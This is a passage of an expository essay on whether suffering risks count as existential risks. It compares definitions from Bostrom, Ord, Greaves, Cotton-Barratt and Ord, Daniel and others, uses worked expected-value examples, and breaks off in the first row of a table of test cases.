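# Whether suffering risks count as existential risks, and how the category is used in argument

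## The two categories and the dispute between them

Philosophers and researchers use the categories of existential risk and suffering risk for the worst ways the long-term future could turn out. An existential risk (x-risk) is a risk of the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. A suffering risk (s-risk) is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, roughly, far more than has ever occurred on Earth. The terms come from different authors with different concerns, and people who use both disagree about how the two categories relate.

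The difficulty is deciding which of three imagined futures the term "existential risk" covers. In the first, humanity dies out next century, quickly and without pain, and nothing like it ever evolves again. In the second, a worldwide dictatorship takes power and never loses it, and people live in fear and poverty for a million years. In the third, a civilisation or machine spreads from star to star and fills the universe with beings in agony.

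Painless extinction is the standard case of existential catastrophe. Permanent misrule usually counts as well. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) lists a lasting totalitarian regime among the outcomes that worry analysts of existential risk at least as much as extinction does. The universe of agony also fits the formal definition, since nothing desirable remains for anyone to develop, but people who use the term often don't have it in mind. A mostly happy universe with agony in one corner may not fit the definition.

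In the broad sense, "existential risk" covers everything in its formal definition, including futures worse than extinction. In the narrow sense, it means only extinction or permanent human disempowerment, where humanity survives but loses control over its future.

### Risks, catastrophes and the reasons for sorting them

A risk is different from the event it threatens. Greaves describes an existential risk as a risk of an existential catastrophe, which is a possible event. Similarly, *Venn diagrams of existential global and suffering*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses "suffering catastrophe" for what happens when an s-risk comes true.

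The distinction matters because a risk can be real even when the catastrophe was never possible. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, counts the first atomic test as the first man-made existential risk. Some people feared at the time that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but on the knowledge then available it had some probability. Uncertainty can also remain after the event. Greaves points out that somebody living just after a totalitarian takeover could not be certain that it was permanent, or therefore whether an existential catastrophe had happened.

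Suffering risks are a subset of existential risks only if every suffering catastrophe would also be an existential catastrophe. A single development, such as the arrival of very powerful AI, can carry risks of both extinction and astronomical suffering, but that overlap does not show whether one category contains the other.

Bostrom starts from three measures of how serious a risk is: its scope (how many people it affects), its intensity (how badly it affects each of them) and its probability. He divides scope into personal, local and global, and intensity into endurable and terminal, which gives six categories. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that the world cannot recover from them. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would be horrible, Bostrom writes, but globally "endurable", because humanity could eventually rebuild.

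In an older comparison, which *The Psychology of Existential Risk* adapted for an experiment, the philosopher Derek Parfit considered peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He held that going from 99% to everyone is a much greater loss than going from peace to 99%, because it also takes away all later generations. If one accepts this, ordinary death tolls are a poor guide to priorities. Greaves adds that even a tiny reduction in the probability of such a catastrophe could plausibly have enormous expected value (its value multiplied by its probability). Bostrom gives a further reason, which is that societies learned to handle fires, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, but could not try again after an existential catastrophe.

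Parfit's comparison covers only how many people are left, not what life is like for the survivors or for whatever replaces them. Max Daniel extended Bostrom's grid to cover this in a talk published as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017). A fatal car crash is terminal for the victim, but being tortured for the rest of one's life with no chance of escape is arguably worse, so the scale of severity has to continue past death. Daniel also extended the scale of scope from all future human generations to all sentient life in the universe. On his account, s-risks are at the far end of both scales.

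### Where the terms came from

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, introduced "existential risk" in the 2002 paper and used it from the start in the broad sense, which covers more than extinction. He sorted existential risks into four groups. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a sudden disaster. In a "crunch", human life continues but can never develop into a technologically enhanced "posthuman" society. In a "shriek", some such society arises but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation changes gradually and irrevocably until almost nothing we value remains. All four descriptions concern good things lost or never achieved, and none mentions suffering.

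The other term grew out of the opposite fear, that humanity would expand into space. Tomasik's essay *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011, revised until 2019) describes ways space colonisation could multiply suffering. Settlers might take wild animals to other planets, where most would die young and painfully, as they do on Earth. Scientists or machines might run huge numbers of simulations containing minds that can feel pain. An advanced civilisation's software might also include "suffering subroutines", useful pieces of code that resemble the pain processes in our brains closely enough to suffer themselves.

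Tomasik personally estimated a roughly 70% chance that space colonisation by humans or their successors would cause more suffering than it reduced. The estimate leaves out happiness and every other good. He thought people who share his values would probably fail if they tried to stop colonisation, and would do better to accept it in exchange for safeguards against suffering.

The short form "s-risk" spread through the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk. Kaj Sotala, whom the institute had recruited, described it on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* as the research arm of the Effective Altruism Foundation in the German-speaking area. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.) David Althaus and Lukas Gloor argued for the category in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks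 of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), noting that Tomasik had "essentially coined the term". Daniel brought it to a wider effective-altruist audience in Boston in 2017. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* made the academic case that s-risks are comparable to extinction risks in both severity and probability. Research on s-risks remains a small field. The Alignment Forum reference entry *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, names only two effective-altruist organisations focused mainly on them, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering.

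### Weighing suffering against happiness

How much happiness would justify an hour of torture? People's answers to this have a lot to do with which futures they fear most.

On a symmetric view, equal amounts of happiness and suffering cancel out. Some amount of happiness is therefore enough to justify the hour, though it may be very large, since it must at least equal the suffering the hour contains. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that give preventing suffering special priority over creating happiness. Some of these views give suffering extra weight, so that the hour must bring about, say, ten or a hundred times as much happiness to make up for it, while others hold that no amount of happiness could.

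The symmetric and weighted views both value a future at *H* − *kS*, where *H* is its total happiness, *S* is its total suffering, and *k* is what Althaus and Gloor call the "normative exchange rate". The symmetric view sets *k* at 1. A future with ten units of happiness for every unit of suffering is far better than an empty universe if *k* is 1 and worse if *k* is 20, even though the empirical forecast is the same. Althaus and Gloor conclude that preventing extinction is good by a person's own standards only if the ratio of happiness to suffering they expect is higher than their exchange rate. Althaus and Gloor thought the expected ratio was above one, plausibly well above it, but they considered the million to one that some effective altruists had suggested to them far too optimistic.

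The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) offers several thought experiments that might lead someone to set *k* above 1. In one, you can die painlessly now, or endure a week of the worst possible torture and then enjoy forty years of perfect bliss in a machine. Many people would choose the painless death. In another, you have time to visit only one of two planets. On the first, which is empty, you could create a million happy beings. On the second, a thousand beings live in misery, and you could give them the means to live happily. According to the essay, many people's intuition is to help the thousand.

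These cases are suggestive, but a defender of symmetry can answer the torture case. The worst torture may be far more intense than the best bliss, so that a week of it contains more suffering than forty years contain happiness. Someone who refuses the bargain for that reason can still accept symmetry. The case of the two planets also involves the separate question of whether we owe anything to beings who do not yet exist.

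Surveys have the same weakness, and those with the more striking results had few respondents. In Reducing Suffering's *A Small Mechanical Turk Survey on Ethics and Animal Welfare*, Tomasik asked people recruited online how many extra years of happy, youthful life they would want in return for being burned alive for one minute. About 45% of the 99 respondents said no number would be enough, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*. But the question had a genie make the offer, and Tomasik noted that some people may have refused because they suspected a trick.

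The best evidence on ordinary opinion comes from *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), which reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. People judged that a population needs more happy than unhappy members to be good on balance, which leans towards the suffering-focused side. But they also thought it good to create new happy people, which is hard to reconcile with the view that only suffering counts. Ordinary opinion seems to fall between the two poles, though that doesn't show which view is correct.

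The extreme position, that no amount of happiness makes up for sufficiently terrible suffering, is supported by argument as well as by gut reactions to torture. Mogensen (2022) derives a version of it in *The weight of suffering* from premises that seem fairly innocent, and Southan lays out the steps in *Summary*. The first premise is that one life of unrelenting torture is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. The second is that enough of those mildly bad lives can outweigh any number of happy lives. By the second premise, creating a billion happy people along with enough mildly bad lives would be worse than creating no one. By the first, a single tortured life is worse than all those mildly bad lives put together, so creating it alongside the billion happy people would also be worse than creating no one. The same reasoning applies to any number of happy people.

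Mogensen finds the conclusion counterintuitive, chiefly because it appears to favour human extinction. If humanity continues, somebody will presumably have such a life eventually, and no number of happy lives could make up for it. One can soften this by placing the threshold at a misery so extreme that it may never occur, or by saying that a view about which populations are better does not by itself determine what we should do. Mogensen also considers rejecting the second supposition, because some lives may be so good that no number of mildly bad ones outweighs them.

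Symmetric and suffering-focused views agree that the universe of agony is the worst of the three futures, and worse than no universe at all. They disagree about painless extinction, which is an immense loss to someone who holds a symmetric view and expects a mostly happy future. Greaves notes that views with a very strong priority on reducing suffering are less likely to count premature extinction as bad, so someone who holds such a view may not consider extinction, the standard example of an existential catastrophe, to be a catastrophe.

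### What is in dispute

The disagreement over classification began inside the Foundational Research Institute. In 2016, Althaus and Gloor objected that Bostrom's definition "lumps together" vast suffering and extinction, and wanted two separate categories. A year later, Daniel introduced s-risks as a subclass of existential risk and called them its worst members, though he allowed that some might fall outside it, depending on how one understands humanity's "potential". The Alignment Forum entry by ignoranceprior and colleagues places s-risks inside the class without that caveat. *Venn diagrams of existential global and suffering* describes both positions as mistakes and holds that the two classes overlap but neither contains the other.

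The other dispute is about how the category is used in argument. An advocate can define existential risk broadly enough to include the universe of agony, which gives nearly everyone a reason to care, and then choose projects as if the term meant only extinction and disempowerment. Philosophers call this a motte and bailey, which means defending the safe version of a claim and then acting on a more contestable one. Daniel said in his talk that he had seen people equate existential risk with extinction risk. Such loose usage could lead to a motte and bailey, but it is not a bad argument in itself.

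One question is whether either class contains the other, and on whose reading of "potential". Another is whether advocates argue from the broad class and then drop part of it when they set priorities. The answers are independent. Even if every s-risk were an existential risk, someone could still use the broad class to persuade and the narrow one to decide. If the classes merely overlap, a careful speaker can still distinguish them.

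## What the definitions of existential risk cover

Whether the universe of agony counts as an existential catastrophe depends on the wording of the definition, which has changed since 2002. For each version, we can ask whether the universe of agony qualifies at all and whether it counts as any worse than painless extinction, which nearly everyone would say it is.

### Bostrom's definition of 2002

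Bostrom's first definition covered disasters that wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth and disasters that "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Intelligent life survives in the universe of agony, so that scenario can only qualify under the second part. Whether it does depends on what "potential" means, which is ambiguous. If it means what a civilisation is able to do, then a technologically advanced civilisation that uses its powers for torture has lost none of it.

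Bostrom evidently meant more than ability. He called a risk terminal if it would leave its victims dead or too crippled to hope for the sort of life they aspire to. His examples include death and a lifetime prison sentence for a single person, and genocide and permanent enslavement for a whole people. Permanent agony clearly fits this definition too.

A future full of suffering is hard to place among Bostrom's four classes. It isn't a bang, because intelligent life continues. If technology stays primitive forever, it is a crunch. If an advanced civilisation is responsible, it is a shriek if things were bad from the start and a whimper if they became bad gradually. But a future counts as a shriek because it achieves little good, which is an odd way to describe what is wrong with a universe full of torture.

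Bostrom came closest to suffering risks when he discussed an "upload", a mind copied from a brain into a computer, that improves itself until nobody can resist it. The world would then reflect the preferences of one egoist and at worst, he noted in a parenthesis, would be "worse than worthless". He classed this world as a shriek because it may achieve only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable. The classification depends only on the good things missing from that world, not on the bad things in it.

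In the 2002 paper, Bostrom also wrote that we should not count it as an existential disaster if humanity chose to die out and it really is better not to exist, as Silenus told King Midas in Greek myth and Schopenhauer later argued. He acknowledged that his definition of a bang assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing.

### The grid of 2013

According to Greaves, the most cited definition is probably the one in Bostrom's (2013) *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which replaced the earlier one. It adds two adjectives, so that extinction counts only if it is "premature", and the potential that matters is potential for "desirable" development. The second adjective means that the definition covers the torturing civilisation, which keeps all its abilities but will never do anything desirable with them.

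Bostrom also redrew his grid. Scope now has five levels: personal, local, global, trans-generational (many generations) and pan-generational (all or almost all future generations). Severity has three levels: imperceptible, endurable and crushing. His personal examples of these are the loss of one hair, the theft of a car and a fatal car crash. Existential risks are at least pan-generational in scope and at least crushing in severity.

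"Crushing" covers both death and a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life, so painless extinction and endless torment can fall in the same category. But the words "at least" allow for something more severe, and the diagram has "hellish" and "cosmic" in brackets at the far ends of its two axes. In a note, Bostrom writes that on some theories of value there are states much worse than death, such as horrible incurable diseases, so one could in principle extend the severity axis to "hellish". He adds that he will not explore this possibility in the paper.

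This note is the clearest sign that the definition covers hellish existential catastrophes, meaning those whose outcome contains so much suffering that it is worse than an empty universe. Bostrom noted this possibility but did not explore it. The extended scope axis is less relevant than it sounds. By "cosmic" he meant a disaster that also destroys the capacity of our part of the universe to produce other intelligent beings, which again concerns minds that never exist. Daniel's later extension of the same axis concerned sentient beings who do exist and suffer.

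Leaving the corner empty affects the rest of the paper, because Bostrom later calculates how much value an existential catastrophe would destroy. He assumes that lives usually have significant positive value and that the values of separate lives add up. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length are possible. Reducing the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or 100 million.

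Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives counts only the good lives that would be lost. That is enough to measure the loss from extinction, but in a hellish catastrophe terrible lives might also take their place. If there were as many terrible lives, and each was as bad as a good life is good, the loss would be equivalent to 2 × 10¹⁶ good lives.

### Where a hellish future fits among the later classes

The 2013 paper replaces the bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers with four classes defined in terms of "technological maturity", the point at which a civilisation has close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity. In flawed realization, it reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity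 in a good state but later permanently loses its prospects, perhaps by meeting hostile aliens.

A hellish future could belong to any class except extinction. A miserable society that never develops counts as stagnation, and a happy galactic civilization that aliens conquer and torture counts as ruination. The futures that worry people most, in which advanced technology multiplies suffering, would mostly be flawed realizations.

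Bostrom defines "dismally" as achieving only a small part of the value that could have been achieved. The universe of agony easily meets that condition, but so do many futures that would be pleasant to live in. His examples of futures that meet the condition include a rich machine civilisation with no consciousness at all, a vast population much less happy than it could have been, and a vast population that is very happy but lacks some other crucial part of a good future.

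Bostrom mentions suffering in two places. He gives an example that he expects people to agree on, in which a small population lives miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological powers go unused. He also writes in a note that if helping wild animals is an important value, then reaching maturity in a way that fails to help them could count as a flawed realization. Even in that case, the flaw is the failure to provide a benefit.

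Extinction also differs from a technologically mature civilisation full of suffering in that we can classify it as an existential catastrophe without making a value judgement. Bostrom says that he specifies extinction and stagnation in purely descriptive terms and the other two classes in normative ones. He compares the concept to that of a democracy. Anyone can see that a jar of pebbles isn't a democracy, but nobody can classify some other cases without taking a stand on values.

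Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to this reliance on values. They argue that the dominant approach in the field defines existential risk by the loss of very large quantities of value, and that this definition rests on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people don't share. This is a good objection to treating a comfortable but unambitious civilisation as a catastrophe comparable to extinction. It is a much weaker objection to including the universe of agony, because people with very different ethical views can agree that it would be terrible.

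The 2013 paper also drops the exemption for extinction and counts all premature extinction, even though some cases may be "relatively benign" on some theories of value. Bostrom says the definition does not require an existential catastrophe to be bad, all things considered, although it will usually be reasonable to assume that it is. He adds that the badness of existential catastrophes is "on no account a conceptual truth", and neither is the rightness of preventing them. One catastrophe might prevent a worse one, as painless extinction would on the eve of a permanent hell.

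He had evidently considered survival that is worse than extinction. In another note he writes that humanity would ideally acquire the means of "collective euthanasia" for the fairly unlikely case that it preferred a quick end after long and careful deliberation. He warns that having them might be beneficial only if humanity had first become wise enough not to use them by mistake.

### Ord's unrecoverable dystopia

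In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's longterm potential. Greaves explains that Ord doesn't mention extinction separately because it would destroy that potential. Ord distinguishes three outcomes by what becomes permanent: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world where civilisation is intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value" (unrecoverable dystopia).

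The universe of agony has to count as a dystopia on this scheme. "Terrible form" describes it well, but "little or no value" doesn't, because its value is far below zero. If "little or no value" is only a description of typical dystopias, the category can still include worse futures, but a strict reading excludes the worst futures of all.

Ord leaves vague how much potential must be lost, but in a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, he says that most of it must be gone and very little remain. A future that keeps most of its value despite a great deal of suffering is therefore not an existential catastrophe in his sense.

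Ord also sorts dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them, as a reference entry on the EA Forum explains. None want an undesired dystopia, some want an enforced one, and most or all want a desired one. Convergence Analysis reproduces passages in which Ord gives three examples of the desired kind. People might forever fail to recognise some important form of harm and so keep inflicting it. They might settle permanently on a single fundamentalist religion. Or they might deliberately replace themselves with machines that turn out to be incapable of feeling. The first example could involve suffering on an enormous scale, if the victims were animals or software that nobody thought could suffer, while the world of unfeeling machines would contain no suffering.

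Which futures count as dystopias also depends on one's moral theory. The EA Forum entry describes a world in which everyone permanently enjoys the life of the most privileged people in today's richest countries. A classical utilitarian might have to call this world a dystopia, because a world designed for positive experience could contain so much more value. The utilitarian would then be using the same word for this comfortable world and for a universe of agony. On a suffering-focused view, a civilisation of unconscious machines may not be a catastrophe.

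### From potential to expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had earlier proposed dropping "potential" from the definition. They imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves only a slight chance of escape. It seems wrong to deny that the takeover is an existential catastrophe, since we have the same reasons to avoid it. But if we call it one and humanity later escapes and recovers, the loss of potential was not permanent. They think this problem arises because potential "isn't binary".

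They instead define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Suppose the future is worth 100 in expectation, life under the regime is worth nothing, and there is a 1% chance of a full recovery. The takeover reduces expected value from 100 to 1, so it is an existential catastrophe whatever happens later. If the chance of escape then disappears, expected value falls from 1 to 0, which is a second catastrophe because all the remaining expected value is lost. If humanity escapes instead, expected value returns to 100. They call such an event an existential "eucatastrophe", borrowing Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

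Greaves compares the two approaches by asking what "potential" could mean. It might mean the value of the best future that is still possible. But that future is still possible under a dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape, so on this reading the dictatorship destroys no potential. It might instead mean how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could from now on. This reading excludes too much, because humanity doesn't act well in many of the scenarios that people worry about, including permanent dictatorship. She concludes that "potential", properly understood, is equivalent to expected value, and that the second term would be less confusing.

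Whether a definition refers to expected value or to potential matters for hellish futures, because expected value can be negative but potential, as the word is ordinarily used, cannot.

One complication with expected value is whose probabilities to use. Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective probabilities in mind, while Greaves prefers evidential ones, which are those the available evidence supports. She tests them on a case in which advanced AI has made a dictatorship permanent, but only its inner circle knows. Life is grim for most people, who reasonably hope to overthrow the regime. If they learned the truth, their estimate of the future's value would fall sharply, and a careless definition would count the discovery as an existential catastrophe. Greaves avoids this by considering only what an event would cause, not what it would reveal. The catastrophe is therefore the takeover, because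 the discovery wouldn't make the regime permanent.

Another complication is how long the harm has to last. Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, more than the total number expected to live after 2200, all of whom live in unrelenting torture. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal.

If the rest of the future is worth 100 and the torture is worth −100, the total is 0, the same as if humanity had gone extinct. A definition based only on expected value would therefore count the sadist's act as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definition would not, since humanity's potential for desirable development after 2200 is intact. Greaves agrees with Bostrom on this and includes permanence in her preferred definition. She does so on practical grounds, because the scenario is unrealistic and the cases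 of real concern are ones where welfare is lower across the whole future. That is a sensible way to focus research, but it means the amount of suffering alone doesn't make an event an existential catastrophe.

### If the future is expected to be bad

So far we have assigned the future a value of 100. Someone who weighs suffering more heavily may value the same forecast differently. The table applies the formula *H* − *kS* from the previous section, where *k* is the exchange rate, to invented quantities.

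| Outcome | Happiness | Suffering | Value if *k* = 1 | Value if *k* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The future as expected | 110 | 10 | 100 | −10 |
| Painless extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Universe of agony | 0 | 100 | −100 | −1,200 |

For somebody with an exchange rate of 12, extinction raises the value of the future from −10 to 0. It causes no loss of expected value, so it isn't an existential catastrophe by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition. It might even be a eucatastrophe, which they define as an event that leaves much more expected value than there was before. It would also be exempt under Bostrom's 2002 paper, if −10 means that it really is worse for humanity to exist. It is still an existential catastrophe under his 2013 definition, which includes all premature extinction. Under Ord's definition, the answer depends on what "potential" means, because the best possible future may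 be wonderful even when the average one is bad, and extinction destroys the chance of it.

Greaves's definitions have particular trouble with this case, because they use extinction as a benchmark. Let *V* be the expected value of the future, *V*ᴄ its expected value if some event C occurred, and *V*x its expected value if humanity immediately and painlessly went extinct. Leaving aside permanence, C is an existential catastrophe if

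*V* − *V*ᴄ > *α*(*V* − *V*x),

where *α* is a large fraction. She suggests 90%, and says that 50% would also be reasonable. With *V* at 100 and *α* at 50%, any event that costs more than 50 is an existential catastrophe, which is what one would want.

With *V* at −10, the right-hand side is 0.5 × (−10 − 0) = −5. Extinction is a loss of −10, which is less than −5, so it doesn't count as an existential catastrophe. An event that changes nothing is a loss of 0, which is more than −5, so it does count. So does an event that improves the future from −10 to −6, which is a loss of −4. Only large improvements don't count.

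Greaves acknowledges that her definitions pick out very bad events only if extinction is enormously bad. She says anyone who denies that extinction is so bad needs a different benchmark, which she doesn't try to supply. She expects such people to want the concept anyway, because they can still regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe. They could use that or the universe of agony as their benchmark, but they would then be picking out different events from those everyone else calls existential catastrophes.

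### How much worse than extinction

For the person with an exchange rate of 1, the future is worth 100. Extinction reduces that value to 0, a loss of 100%. The universe of agony reduces it to −100, a loss of 200%. A third future, pleasant but deeply disappointing, has a value of 5, a loss of 95%.

By expected value, then, the disappointing future and extinction are close together, and the universe of agony is far worse than either. If the measure is instead how much of humanity's potential each future achieves, the disappointing future scores 5%, while extinction and the universe of agony both score zero, the lowest possible score, however much suffering the latter contains. One could extend the scale below zero and give the universe of agony −100%, but the scale would then just measure expected value.

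Bostrom's "small part" of the attainable value and Ord's "little or no value" both have this limit if used as measures. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes a similar division when it says an exclusive focus on existential risk would make sense if likely futures were either extremely good or "comparatively worthless".

The three futures differ in expected value, but a definition based on expected value only classifies a loss as above or below some threshold. With a threshold of 50, losses of 95, 100 and 200 all get the same label, so the difference between them is lost unless the numbers are kept as well.

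All of these definitions can therefore include a permanent universe of agony, but most don't reflect how much worse it is than extinction, and those that use expected value reflect it only in the calculation that determines whether the label applies. Suppose the estimated existential risk this century is 2%, and that extinction would lose 100 points of value and the universe of agony 200. The expected loss is then 2 points if the whole risk is of extinction, and 4 if it is all of the universe of agony.

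## Which suffering risks are existential risks

The usual definitions of existential risk can include the universe of agony. Whether they include every suffering risk also depends on how much suffering a suffering risk must involve, how severe that suffering must be and how long it must last. People who work on suffering risks have answered these questions differently, and the main organisation in the field has changed its answer.

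### The definition in Daniel's talk

Max Daniel's 2017 talk, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's written version, opens with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*. Greta, a copy of a human mind stored in a device, refuses to run her owner's smart home. To break her will, an operator speeds up her experience of time so that she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Daniel says that the story is not an s-risk because only one mind suffers, though the suffering is severe enough. It would be an s-risk if a vast population of minds like Greta suffered this way.

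He defines an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering that adds up to far more than has ever occurred on Earth. His standard of severity is the life of a hen in a battery cage, which he takes to be worse than no life. He adds in the transcript of the talk, *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, that the suffering is involuntary, so the pain that marathon runners accept presumably wouldn't count, whatever its total.

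Daniel calls s-risks the worst existential risks because he ranks them highest in both scope and severity. A permanent outcome in which a great deal of suffering replaces everything valuable is clearly an existential catastrophe. But only the worst s-risks fit that description. By definition, an s-risk need only involve a certain minimum amount of suffering, and the rest of the universe could be doing very well.

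*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, by Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor, cites an estimate by Bostrom that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of those minds suffered terribly, there would be 10¹⁶ victims, as many as all the human lives Bostrom thought possible on Earth over the next billion years. That would meet Daniel's definition of a suffering risk, but if the other minds were blissfully happy, hardly anything valuable would be missing.

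### Headaches in utopia

A large enough civilisation can easily pass a fixed threshold of suffering. If settlers turned a million planets into copies of today's Earth, those planets would produce more suffering within a few thousand years than Earth has in its whole history, although life on each would be no worse than ours. It is far from obvious that this would be a catastrophe.

The Center on Long-Term Risk eventually gave up the fixed threshold. Gloor, who used to work there, explained why in a comment under *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, Michael Aird's post arguing for overlapping classes. Under the old definition, a "galaxy-wide utopia where people still suffer headaches every now and then" could qualify as an s-risk. People took this to mean that someone wanted to prevent the entire utopia, and many told Gloor and his colleagues that they found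 this off-putting. Gloor says nobody at the Center ever intended to prevent such a utopia.

Gloor's second reason is that if the label covers outcomes that even a strongly suffering-focused person wouldn't bother to work on, others may conclude that s-risks in general are unimportant. He wanted a definition under which s-risks are unlikely to be negligible for most people who care about the long-term future, with a possible exception for anyone who considers a utopia as good as a dystopia is bad. He granted that s-risks might still be negligible in practice if very bad futures are improbable or nobody can find a way to prevent them.

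According to Aird, the Center on Long-Term Risk still used the old definition in December 2019, with a note that it might soon change, and had replaced it by 2022. The Center's essay by Althaus and Gloor now defines s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", where an amount is significant if it is large relative to the expected future suffering that we can influence. Suffering in a distant galaxy that we can never reach, for example, does not raise the threshold.

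Suppose there is a 1% chance of a hell with 100,000 units of suffering and a 99% chance of a utopia whose headaches add up to 10 units. Expected suffering is 0.01 × 100,000 + 0.99 × 10, or about 1,010 units. The utopia is no longer an s-risk, because its headaches are about 1% of that amount. The hell clearly is one, with about 99 times the expected suffering.

But this works only for someone who thinks the hell is possible. A person who is certain of the utopia expects 10 units of suffering, all from the headaches, so the new definition, read literally, makes the headaches significant again. That doesn't conflict with Gloor's second reason, because headaches would be the top priority for a suffering-focused person who was certain of the utopia, but it does little for his first. Also, two people who agree about everything that would happen in some future can now disagree about whether it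 is an s-risk because they have different expectations about the other possible futures.

The revised definition also leaves out happiness. Like the old one, it classifies events by how much suffering they cause, while the definitions of existential risk classify them by how much of a good future they take away. Changing the unit used to measure suffering does not connect it to the loss of a good future.

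### Other thresholds

Sotala and Gloor define s-risks almost exactly as Daniel does, but they also distinguish three outcomes. In an "astronomical suffering outcome", a fraction of the population at some time endures hellish suffering, enough to outweigh all the suffering in Earth's history. In a "net suffering outcome", predominantly unhappy lives outnumber predominantly happy ones at some time. In a "pan-generational net suffering outcome", predominantly unhappy lives outnumber predominantly happy ones among everyone who will ever live.

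A galaxy where one person in a thousand lives in torment has only an astronomical suffering outcome. If a war then makes most of the population miserable for a century, it also has a net suffering outcome, and if later happiness never outweighs the total suffering, that outcome is pan-generational. According to Sotala and Gloor, classical utilitarians would want to avoid the first two outcomes but might accept them in exchange for a larger amount of happiness, while they would want to avoid pan-generational net suffering under all circumstances.

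Sotala and Gloor classify these risks more carefully than Daniel's talk does, which came from the same institute in the same year. They place futures of negative value in the worst category of existential risks and treat the remaining suffering outcomes as less severe. Whether those outcomes are worse than extinction depends on one's values. Their method is crude, though, because it counts every happy life as +1 and every unhappy life as −1. Even if happiness and suffering of equal intensity matter equally, a minority in extreme agony could outweigh a mildly contented majority, and counting lives this way would miss that.

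Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering has kept the fixed threshold. According to Rozas (2023), in *Review of the book*, Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) defines s-risks as risks that the future contains astronomical amounts of total suffering on an unprecedented scale. "Total" here means without subtracting happiness. The Center likewise refers to suffering far beyond anything that has occurred in history. Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) gives the relative definition in its first answer and the fixed one in the answer that compares s-risks with existential risks.

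Baumann (2017) also sorts s-risks by how they come about. An s-risk is "incidental" if an efficient solution to some problem happens to involve a lot of suffering, and "agential" if somebody actively wants to cause harm, out of sadism or as part of a conflict. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* follows a later version of the scheme that adds "natural" s-risks, in which the suffering arises without anyone's intervention, as it does among wild animals. The incidental and natural kinds are the most likely to fall outside existential risk, because a civilisation can cause or tolerate such suffering while it does well by its own standards.

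### Fates worse than death

A related concept avoids thresholds altogether. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, calls a risk "hyperexistential" if it threatens a fate worse than death. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), Yudkowsky gives a precise benchmark: the outcome must be worse than an AI's quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. (The paperclips stand for any worthless thing that a badly designed AI might produce without limit.)

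Yudkowsky wants the concept because of a problem in AI design. If engineers gave an AI a complete mathematical description *V* of everything humans value, a single flipped sign would make it maximise −*V* and bring about whatever humans consider worst. He would prefer that early systems did not contain such a description. If a system were built only to avoid side effects its operators had not approved, a flipped sign would not direct it towards anything worse than turning the world into paperclips.

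A hyperexistential risk need not be an s-risk. If an AI kept the whole human population in misery for a hundred years and then killed everyone, that would be worse than killing them at once, but a century of misery on one planet doesn't vastly exceed all past suffering. Conversely, the future with 10¹⁶ victims among 10²⁵ minds is an s-risk by the fixed threshold, but on a symmetric view it is far better than paperclips and so not a hyperexistential risk. An outcome that meets Yudkowsky's benchmark is close to a hellish existential catastrophe, except that the suffering need not last.

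### Six test cases

We can test whether all suffering risks are existential risks by considering possible futures one at a time. The table values each future using the earlier formula, *H* − *kS*, where the exchange rate *k* is 1 on the symmetric view and 12 on the suffering-focused view. The quantities are invented. The best attainable future contains 100 units of happiness and no suffering, so it is worth 100 on either view.

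An outcome counts as existential if humanity dies out prematurely or if more than half of the attainable value is permanently lost. "More than half" follows Ord's remark that most of humanity's potential must be lost. For suffering catastrophes, the table uses the fixed threshold. The last two columns show the verdict and, in brackets, the value of the whole future.

| Case | Happiness / suffering | Suffering catastrophe? | Existential on a symmetric view? | Existential on a suffering-focused view? |
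|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Painless extinction | 0 / 0 | No | Yes (0) | Yes (0) |
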